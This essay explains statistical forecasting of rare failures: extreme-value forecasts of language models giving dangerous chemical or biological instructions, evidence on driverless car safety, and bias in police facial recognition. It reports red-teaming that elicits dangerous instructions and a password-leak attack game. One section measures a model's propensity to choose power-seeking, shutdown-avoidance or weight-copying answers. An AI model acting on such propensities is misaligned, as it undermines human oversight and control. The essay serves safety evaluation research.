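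Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, explains why we should expect a straight line. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem shows that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of a large sample's maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the chance that the maximum is at most *x* is exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ)/β)), where μ sets the position and β the spread. For large *x*, the chance that the maximum exceeds *x* is therefore close to e^(−(*x* − μ)/β), whose logarithm, −(*x* − μ)/β, is a straight line in *x*.

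The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies to these scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy. A language model's average error falls along a power law as developers train it for longer, and drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a little like longer training. This analogy is a reason to try the straight line, but it doesn't prove that the line holds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, add that the line can fail even when the family is right. The maximum of normally distributed scores also approaches a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the normal tail keeps bending downwards, so a straight line fitted to part of it eventually overestimates the risk.

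### Nineteen dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out instructions. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer. They then measured the probability *p* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them would reply to each query with one fixed sentence of instructions. They repeatedly used 100 to 1,000 of the queries as a test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment, and compared each forecast with the highest *p* in that deployment.

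For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores in the test set instead of a line to the top ten. They call this the log-normal baseline. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *p* in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
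| Share of queries with *p* above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest *p*, an error of 1.7 means that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. The line came within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and its underestimates also tended to be smaller. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

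If the 72% figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error from 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline hardly improved.

A model can word the same instructions in many ways, and a fixed sentence captures only one of them. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The forecasts of the highest *p* were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75% of cases they were right about whether it would exceed one half. However, measuring 1,000 queries this way takes at least 100,000 answers, so a test with few queries can still require many checks. An outside tester who sees only finished answers needs this many samples unless she can find a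 way to estimate small probabilities from fewer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses that problem. It estimates each query's risk with less computation and uses those estimates in an extreme-value forecast. The data were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, for a total of 7,725 queries. A random 30% served as the test set, and the other 70% stood in for deployment. This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set and a random split leaves paraphrases of almost every request in both.

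Jones and colleagues also used their forecasts to plan further testing. They considered a red teamer with a fixed budget who can generate more attack queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better one. The forecasts were right about which option would find the riskier query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

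### Power-seeking under ordinary instructions

A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it. Companies adapt a chatbot to a job with a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the user's message. Some of these instructions might make bad choices more likely. Jones and colleagues had Claude write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, with various personalities. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers. In one answer, the model would seek power, try to avoid being switched off, or try to copy its weights or important information elsewhere. Here *p* is the probability that the model picks that answer under a given system prompt.

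Across the three kinds of behaviour, the forecasts of the highest *p* were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Forecasts are most useful for questions where no system prompt in the test set had pushed *p* above one half. The gap was narrower on those questions, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. When the researchers averaged the model's answers over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

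The line's forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model choose the bad answer were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with about four for the baseline. These results show that the method can work without hostile queries. They are weaker evidence about power-seeking itself because, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

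### What a line through ten points can miss

In a test of 100 queries, the ten highest scores cover shares from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. On a logarithmic scale, a forecast for 90,000 queries extends the line through these ten points by almost three times the range they cover, so one unusual query among the ten can change the forecast a lot. Jones and colleagues halved the error in their forecasts of the share of queries above a threshold by averaging over many random test sets, but a tester with only one test set can't do this.

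They also noticed that their forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they looked. In a May 2026 preprint, Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to the fitting procedure. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, the ten scores scatter at random around their expected positions, and least squares turns that scatter into extra slope on average. The table gives their results for ten points, in units of the amount by which the true score rises when the number of queries grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.72.

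| Size of deployment relative to test | Average overshoot | Same effect as multiplying the deployment by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 1.53 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 2.26 | 9.6 |

On average, a forecast for 100,000 queries based on a test of 1,000 would be about right for 460,000. This implies that the fitted line climbs about a third too fast. A cautious developer may welcome forecasts that are too high, but the margin comes from how the line is fitted and is unrelated to how serious the harm would be. Fitting more points does not reliably solve the problem. For a deployment ten times the size of the test, forecasts become too low on average once the fit uses more than about 80 points.

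A more dangerous error occurs when the test set contains no examples of a rare type of failure. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that almost always works. A random test of 1,000 queries misses the trick 90% of the time, but a deployment of 100,000 queries will almost certainly include it. When the test misses it, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, so a line fitted to them can't reflect the trick. Schwarzer and Niekum call this the occupancy term of the forecast error. The chance that it arises is the chance that the test misses the type multiplied by the chance that the deployment includes it. A developer therefore still needs a test large enough to include every important type of failure, even if she no longer needs to see the model fail.

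Their measurements on natural prompts suggest that small tests often produce forecasts that are too low. They took 85,601 messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Using test sets of 44 prompts, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, for eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

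Whether a forecast is too high or too low can also depend on the size of the test. On a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, with the deployment always ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and far too high with 25,000. So the overshoot that Jones and colleagues found on their own queries doesn't guarantee that a forecast for another model or behaviour will err on the safe side.

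These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as real use. That was true in the experiments on the nineteen substances, because the same model produced both sets of queries from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues didn't test a shift between the two, and they warn that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested such a shift in a game where a small Qwen3 model has to keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment only the other four families, the forecast was too low for 67 of 70 passwords. The typical error (root mean square) grew from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to 3.7. AdvBench and HarmBench prompts bear little resemblance to the messages people send to chatbots, so a forecast from a public benchmark could easily go wrong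 in the same way.

Jones and colleagues suggest running the method on live traffic, though they didn't try it. A developer would track the highest *p* so far and forecast how much longer the service could run at low risk, updating the line as queries came in. The test queries would then be real ones, but a new kind of attack could still arrive after the latest forecast. Testers could also oversample dangerous cases and reweight the results, as researchers have done with self-driving cars, but they would need to know where those cases are.

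### Training a model to match the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum try to correct forecasting errors by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They calculate the squared gap between the forecast and true risks over a range of deployment sizes, which they call the forecastability loss, then adjust the model's parameters to reduce it.

A model can become easier to predict by failing more often. In one example from the password game, the riskiest prompt had a forecast 35% chance of revealing the password, but the true chance was 93%. After training, the forecast and the true chance were both about 98%. The researchers therefore blocked any change that improved the forecast by raising a prompt's risk, and penalised drift from the model's original behaviour.

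In the main version of the game, each password had a test set of 44 prompts and a deployment of 891. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks the researchers had optimised by computer, so the test usually contained none and the deployment about three. Training cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't seen. The typical miss fell from 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. Ordinary training to keep the password secret cut the squared error less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts over 100 times as much.

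Both kinds of training also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. A developer has little use for a more precise forecast of a risk that small. The experiment therefore shows that training can reshape the tail, but not that this would improve release decisions.

The second experiment used a program that had to cross a small grid without stepping on traps. Dense layouts of traps made up about 0.15% of the tasks. The new training cut the squared error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training (15-fold). After a simple correction learned from the training tasks, the new training cut the error 52-fold and ordinary training cut it 26-fold. The program's worst shortfall from the best possible score on new layouts also fell to less than a third of what it had been.

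On larger models, the gains depended heavily on the training details. A first run of the password game on a model with 8 billion parameters, 13 times the size of the original, cut the squared error by a factor of only 1.4. A higher learning rate and smaller batches of passwords raised that factor to 34. In a harder version of the game on a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers also searched complete answers for the password, in case the training had only taught the model to reveal it later in the reply. The model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 answers before the training and in none afterward. The zero-failure bound would be about 0.04% if those answers were independent, but they included four answers to each prompt.

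In the experiments on natural prompts, training on the toxic WildChat messages reduced the forecast error in all twelve runs, by average factors of 5 to 326 depending on the size of the model, but the models stopped working. The researchers tried three of them on 16 ordinary prompts and got no usable replies. Most replies consisted of asterisks. The penalty meant to prevent this measured the model's behaviour at the wrong point in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. After a revised version of the training, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

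The remedy also requires the developer to know about the rare failure in advance. In the password game, the training data included the optimised attacks, and only the passwords were new in the final test. Even in the experiment where the test and deployment prompts came from different families, the model had trained on both families. If the developer has collected no examples of a type of failure, the training has none from which to correct the forecast.

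## Self-driving cars and the miles needed to show they are safe

Developers who forecast a chatbot's rare failures have to guess what people will ask it. A company that runs driverless cars has a log of every mile they drive, so it can calculate how often they crash. Its death rate is still hard to judge. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a fleet can run for years before its record contains enough deaths to compare with that rate.

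### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. They were writing for RAND, an American research institute, and treated each mile as a check with the same small chance of a death. In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. A fleet that drives *n* miles without a death has a zero-failure bound of about 3/*n*, which falls to the human rate when

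3/*n* = 1.09/100,000,000, or *n* ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the roughly 275 million miles needed to show they are safe. When this estimate was made, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, since they assume that nobody dies. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would average 2.4 deaths over that distance, and would have only a 9% chance of finishing it without any. A tester who expects some deaths has to compare two rates instead. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's lower rate, the distance that gives an 80% chance of showing the difference at the usual 5% significance level is about

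*n* = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The two numbers in the numerator are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With λ₀ at 1.09 and λ₁ at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the hundred cars. Five billion miles would give only a 50% chance of detecting this 20% improvement. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so smaller improvements take many more miles to show, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion. Improvements in more common outcomes take far fewer miles to show.

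| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because the calculation treats the human rate as known and fixed, although that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. They concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before they put cars on the market, and recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

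### Counting what engineers knew beforehand

RAND's calculation ignores what engineers learned about the car before it reached the road. They may have simulation results or have verified a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) showed how to include such evidence without overstating it.

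An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior, which engineers can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a more limited statement, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the car after the test.

If nobody dies, the most pessimistic prior puts the 90% exactly at the goal, giving the car no credit for being any better. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because among the unacceptable rates that is the one a clean record has most trouble ruling out. The engineers therefore start with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. By the likelihood ratio for a clean run, this takes

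*n* = ln(19/9)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of RAND's figure. Engineers who start only 10% confident need 476 million miles, and those who start 50% confident need 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. Zhao and colleagues point out that the two kinds of confidence mean different things. Only the Bayesian 95% is the probability that the car's rate is below the human rate.

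The entire reduction in required miles comes from the engineers' initial belief. Engineers who were already 95% confident would not need to drive at all, so a regulator has to examine the evidence for that belief at least as closely as the road test. The method protects against unjustified detail in the initial belief, but it can't detect that 90% confidence was too high.

In the 90% case, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove implies that a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because, after a death, the most pessimistic prior assumes that a car which meets the goal is as safe as hardware could ever allow. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death during the test would be almost impossible for such a car, so it is strong evidence that the goal was missed. A less extreme limit would make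 this increase considerably smaller. In practice, the company would probably redesign the car after a death, which could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

### Testing hard situations more often than they occur

Simulations can produce failures that would take too long to encounter on the road. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one drive in 1,000, the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of those drives, and it never crashes otherwise. The car then crashes in 2 of every 100,000 drives. A tester who simulates 10,000 random drives will get only about ten with such a pedestrian, and she has an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

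With importance sampling, she instead puts the pedestrian in half of the 10,000 simulated drives, and about 100 of those 5,000 drives end in a crash. She then weights each drive by its frequency in real traffic divided by its frequency in the test. For the pedestrian drives, the weight is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the 100 crashes count as 0.2. Dividing by all 10,000 drives gives 2 in 100,000, which is the correct rate.

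The weights depend on what the tester knows about real traffic. If pedestrians actually step out in one drive in 200, the true crash rate is 10 in 100,000, but she will still report 2 in 100,000. Her margin of error will be only about 20% either way, because it reflects the number of simulated crashes and not possible errors in the weights. Running more simulations would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

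A hazard that is missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the road. In May 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. Passing cars then blocked its view of the officer, and it rolled forward and crashed, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes the company's recall filing. Suppose a car meets an officer directing traffic in one drive in 10,000 and crashes half the time. This would add 5 crashes per 100,000 drives, more than twice as many as the pedestrians cause, and a simulator without police officers would miss all of them.

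Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against a milder mistake, looking for failures in the wrong part of the simulation. They draw a share α of the runs from the region where they expect failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. This limits each run's weight to at most 1/(1 − α), so an unexpected failure elsewhere still counts but cannot dominate the estimate.

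One test of importance sampling simulated a car that has to brake behind another. The starting speeds and distances would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3. It crashed in about 0.85% of runs. With more runs, the upper bound from importance sampling approached the true crash rate much faster than the bound from random runs did.

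The gain was small for a simulated drone with twelve variables describing its motion. After a million runs, the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with random runs, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The search for the failure-prone region had missed some failures. The ordinary runs kept the bound valid but could not restore the lost efficiency. Both systems failed in roughly one run in a hundred, so neither experiment shows how well the method works for events as rare as a fatal crash.

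### What 271 million driverless miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. They were adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), so the total must have passed RAND's 275 million in July. RAND had correctly considered that distance out of reach for test fleets, but Waymo covered most of it by running a taxi service.

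Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 95% fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 55. These figures imply the counts below. The last row applies RAND's national death rate.

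| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 |
| Deaths | about 3 | no separate figure |

There are enough injury crashes for a firm comparison. Chance could shift a count of 182 by about 15% either way, much less than the gap between the two columns. The comparison of serious crashes is also convincing, even though Waymo had only three. If Waymo was lucky and would normally have had eight, that would still be 86% below the human figure.

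Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries in one category, and Clubic reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to separate them. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the zero-failure bound is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. If each killed one person, the upper bound is 2.9. A fleet with a twentieth of the serious crashes is unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do, but this is an inference from other crashes. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need another 55 years to reach the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated for showing a 20% improvement.

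The figure of three expected deaths is rough because the national rate behind it dates from 2013 and includes motorways and motorcycles. The rate also counts a death in a two-car crash once, although that crash would appear in the records of both cars. Waymo advises against national benchmarks because risk varies from place to place. In its comparison, which covers data through March 2026, human drivers had 0.12 serious crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.44 in San Francisco.

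The same edition shows that results from a single city can establish little. It reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Austin and Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 2.7 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Austin and 1.2 in Atlanta. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had no serious crashes 7% of the time in Austin and 29% of the time in Atlanta.

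Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but an outside study had largely similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

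Some of the choices behind the comparison favour Waymo. The comparison raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Many of Waymo's cars also drive with nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Crashes that set off an airbag depend much less on who is in the car, and these were also down by 82% in the March edition, so empty cars probably explain little of the gap.

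Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars are being compared with human-driven cars, some of them old. Part of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which many people could have in their own cars. Waymo replies that it measures the change from today's traffic. That is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the service prevents, but it doesn't isolate how well the software drives. The software also changes, so the current version has driven only some of the 271 million miles.

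### Crashes without miles, and hazards without crashes

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required since 2021. Companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Any contact with a vehicle, a person or property counts as a crash. Infobae found 797 such crashes for Waymo in six months. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

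The miles come from Waymo, which publishes them in a separate file. Without them, the federal reports are easy to misread. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, welcomed his institute's study results but warned that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

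The reports also lack some of the details needed to classify a crash. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the severity as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. The serious category contains only about three crashes, so three unknown cases could double it if they turned out to be serious. Rule changes also make trends harder to track. NHTSA amended its order in June 2025, and Waymo (2025) had to combine two federal files to cover crashes through the end of that month.

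Companies that test cars in California with a human at the wheel also report disengagements, which are the times control passes from the automated system to the driver. The rate of disengagements per mile is easy to calculate but does not show what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat this rate as a measure of safety. As a system improves, drivers may trust it more and intervene less often, even when they should. A company that wants a better rate also has an incentive to reduce disengagements rather than danger.

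Other problems don't involve crashes. In early March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*.

A more serious case followed in November. On the 5th, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, the Bulgarian newspaper Sega reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*. The DMV's spokesman said the cars had repeatedly driven into zones with workers and machinery, and that similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo replied that it had temporarily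 limited commercial freeway trips in every market where it offered them and was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo's recall filing listed eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, so a count of crashes would not reveal the problem. Waymo's comparison with human drivers could not have revealed it either, because its benchmarks leave out freeways. To calculate a failure rate from the eleven incidents, a regulator would need to know how many closed lanes the cars had encountered. The DMV acted without that number, which seems reasonable when cars keep driving into places where people are working.

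## Police facial recognition and ten false alerts

From September 2024 to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned 3,147,436 faces, received 2,077 alerts and judged ten of them false. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. Campaigners take this as a sign of bias, while the Met calls the imbalance statistically insignificant. The dispute depends on how many of the scanned faces were Black, which the total does not show. California's regulator had a similar gap in its data, because it knew how often driverless cars had entered closed lanes but not how many closed lanes they had come across.

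### How the cameras raise an alert

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a street camera with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. Most of these people are suspects or wanted by the courts, but some are missing or at risk. The software scores how closely each face resembles each photograph. If the best score reaches a preset match threshold, officers get an alert, compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person.

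A false alert happens when the software matches a passer-by to somebody else's photograph. A missed match happens when someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but causes more missed matches. The Met usually uses a threshold of 0.64 on software from the Japanese company NEC, while Essex Police use 55 on software from the Israeli company Corsight. These numbers can't be compared because each product has its own scale.

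Police can discover a false alert by looking at the pictures or talking to the person. They can't count missed matches in ordinary use, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past the cameras. Researchers measure missed matches by putting volunteers on a watchlist and having them walk past.

### One in 315,000 faces or one in 208 alerts

The Met advertises a false alert rate of 0.0003%, which is ten false alerts divided by all the faces scanned, or about one in 315,000. This is the chance that someone who walks past a camera triggers a false alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the chance that the match is wrong, which is ten in 2,077 alerts, or 0.48% (one in 208).

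The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras. If a tenth as many had passed, the Met would have had about 207 correct alerts and the same ten false ones. That share would have risen to 4.6%, although an innocent passer-by would have been no more likely to be misidentified. According to deployment records cited by the South West Londoner, the share fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure could come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them false, and the fall could partly reflect better-chosen watchlists or locations.

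Neither rate shows whether the system treats Black and other passers-by alike. Checking that requires dividing the number of false alerts involving Black people by the number of Black faces scanned.

### Eight out of ten

The consequences for the ten people were fairly minor. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for under five minutes each. False alerts can have worse consequences. In February 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after one, although he showed them several identity documents.

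The privacy group Big Brother Watch (2025) called it disturbing that 80% of those wrongly flagged were Black. In its annual report, the Met replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant", as quoted in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The Met does not say which test it used in either the quoted passage or its press release.

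An exact binomial test is the obvious choice for so few events. If the software is equally likely to misidentify anyone, the chance that a given false alert involves a Black person equals the Black share *b* of the scanned crowd. The chance that exactly *k* of ten do so is

C(10, *k*) × *b*^*k* × (1 − *b*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from ten. If 40% of the crowd was Black, the chance is 1.06% for eight, 0.16% for nine and 0.01% for ten. Adding these gives a chance of about 1.2% for eight or more. If half the crowd was Black, it is 5.5%.

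| Black share of the scanned crowd | Chance that eight or more of ten false alerts involve Black people | False alert rate for Black people relative to others, from the eight and two observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% | 16 times |
| 34% | 0.4% | 7.8 times |
| 40% | 1.2% | 6 times |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4 times |
| 60% | 17% | 2.7 times |

By this test, the imbalance is significant if less than about 49% of the crowd was Black. A tester equally interested in an imbalance the other way would normally double the probabilities, which lowers the threshold to about 44%. The Met's verdict could therefore be right or wrong, depending on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black.

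The Met's press release gives no ethnic breakdown of the three million faces. The Met says it immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of anyone who isn't wanted, so it can't produce a breakdown now. The nearest substitute is the ethnic makeup of the areas where it sent the cameras. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) lists three of these areas from 2024 with large Black populations: Thornton Heath (40%), Northumberland Park (36%) and Deptford High Street (34%). Garbett, a Green Party politician, found that over half of that year's deployments were in areas with an above-average Black population. She accuses the Met of withholding the data needed to check its claims.

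The imbalance would be significant even if the Black share of the whole crowd matched the highest share among these three populations. But the people on a shopping street are not a sample of local residents, and the Met also used the cameras at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture. A Black share near one half seems unlikely for the year as a whole, but the residents' figures can't rule it out. In future, the Met could estimate the share cheaply by having observers record the apparent ethnicity of a random sample of passers-by. A sample of 1,000 would give the share to within about three percentage points. The force must already judge ethnicity by eye in some cases, since it reports the ethnicity of all ten people but stopped only six of them.

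Even if the Black share was one half, a statistically insignificant result would be poor evidence that the system is fair. Suppose that 40% of the crowd is Black and that the software is twice as likely to misidentify a Black passer-by as anyone else. On average, 57% of false alerts would then involve Black people. With ten alerts, the test detects bias only if at least eight involve Black people, which would happen about 13% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference requires about 50 false alerts. The Met would need five years to collect that many, and would probably have changed the software by then.

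Even a significant result would not prove that the algorithm is at fault, because the more Black faces there are on a watchlist, the more chances the software has to match a Black passer-by to the wrong one. To separate this effect from a flaw in the software, the Met would also have to publish the make-up of its watchlists.

The absolute risks are small. For a crowd that was 40% Black, the figures imply one false alert for every 157,000 Black faces and one for every 944,000 others. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests keeping the false alert rate below one in 1,000. Both rates are well below that limit, so a system can meet the standard while misidentifying one group six times as often as another.

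### The dispute over the Met's accuracy study

The Met also cites a controlled test of its software, the *Equitability study* (2023) by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In 2026, the force won a court case over whether its use of the cameras was lawful. In its statement afterward, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, it repeated that this testing had found the system "accurate and balanced with regard to ethnicity and gender" at the thresholds the force uses, and gave a newer count of 12 false alerts in a year.

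In August 2025, just before the Carnival, the Guardian reported that an expert had rejected the Met's claim that the study supported bias-free use. According to the OECD's *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns*, which collects the coverage with AI-written summaries, the expert thought the data were insufficient to support the claim.

The objection is plausible because the laboratory collected its data from only 401 volunteers, and a group that small produces very few false alerts to compare at strict thresholds. The laboratory later tested the Essex system on the same volunteers' recordings and published enough detail to show how few false alerts there were.

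### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police began using Corsight's software in August 2024. In May 2025, critics pointed out that the force's original equality assessment relied on tests of other software. In that assessment, the force promised to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to ensure fairness, a figure from the National Physical Laboratory's test of the NEC system. The force replied that it had already commissioned two studies of its own system, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the same laboratory. Both came out in March 2026.

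| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 paid actors | 401 people from extras agencies and the police cadets |
| Setting | Working police vans in Chelmsford, February 2025 | Video recorded in London and Cardiff, summer 2022 |
| Software | Corsight, as installed in the vans | Corsight Apollo 4, run on the recordings |
| Correct matches at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
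| Difference in correct matches | Black participants about 10 points ahead of White ones; significant | Black participants 3 points ahead of White ones; not significant |
| False alerts reported | 6, of which 4 involved Black participants | 7 at threshold 55, from 3 people, 2 of them Black |

The Cambridge researchers recorded 2,251 observations, of which 536 (24%) were of Black participants. Four of the six false alerts involved Black participants. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more would do so about 3% of the time. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the researchers called the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If just one of those four alerts had involved someone else, the probability would have been 15%, too high to support that conclusion.

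Essex Police describe the same study differently. In *Equality impact assessment* (2026), Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who authorises the force's deployments, wrote that there was no disparity in incorrect identification. He was summarising results at a threshold of 55, so both accounts might be correct if some of the six alerts occurred only at lower thresholds. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force states more broadly that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark about chance.

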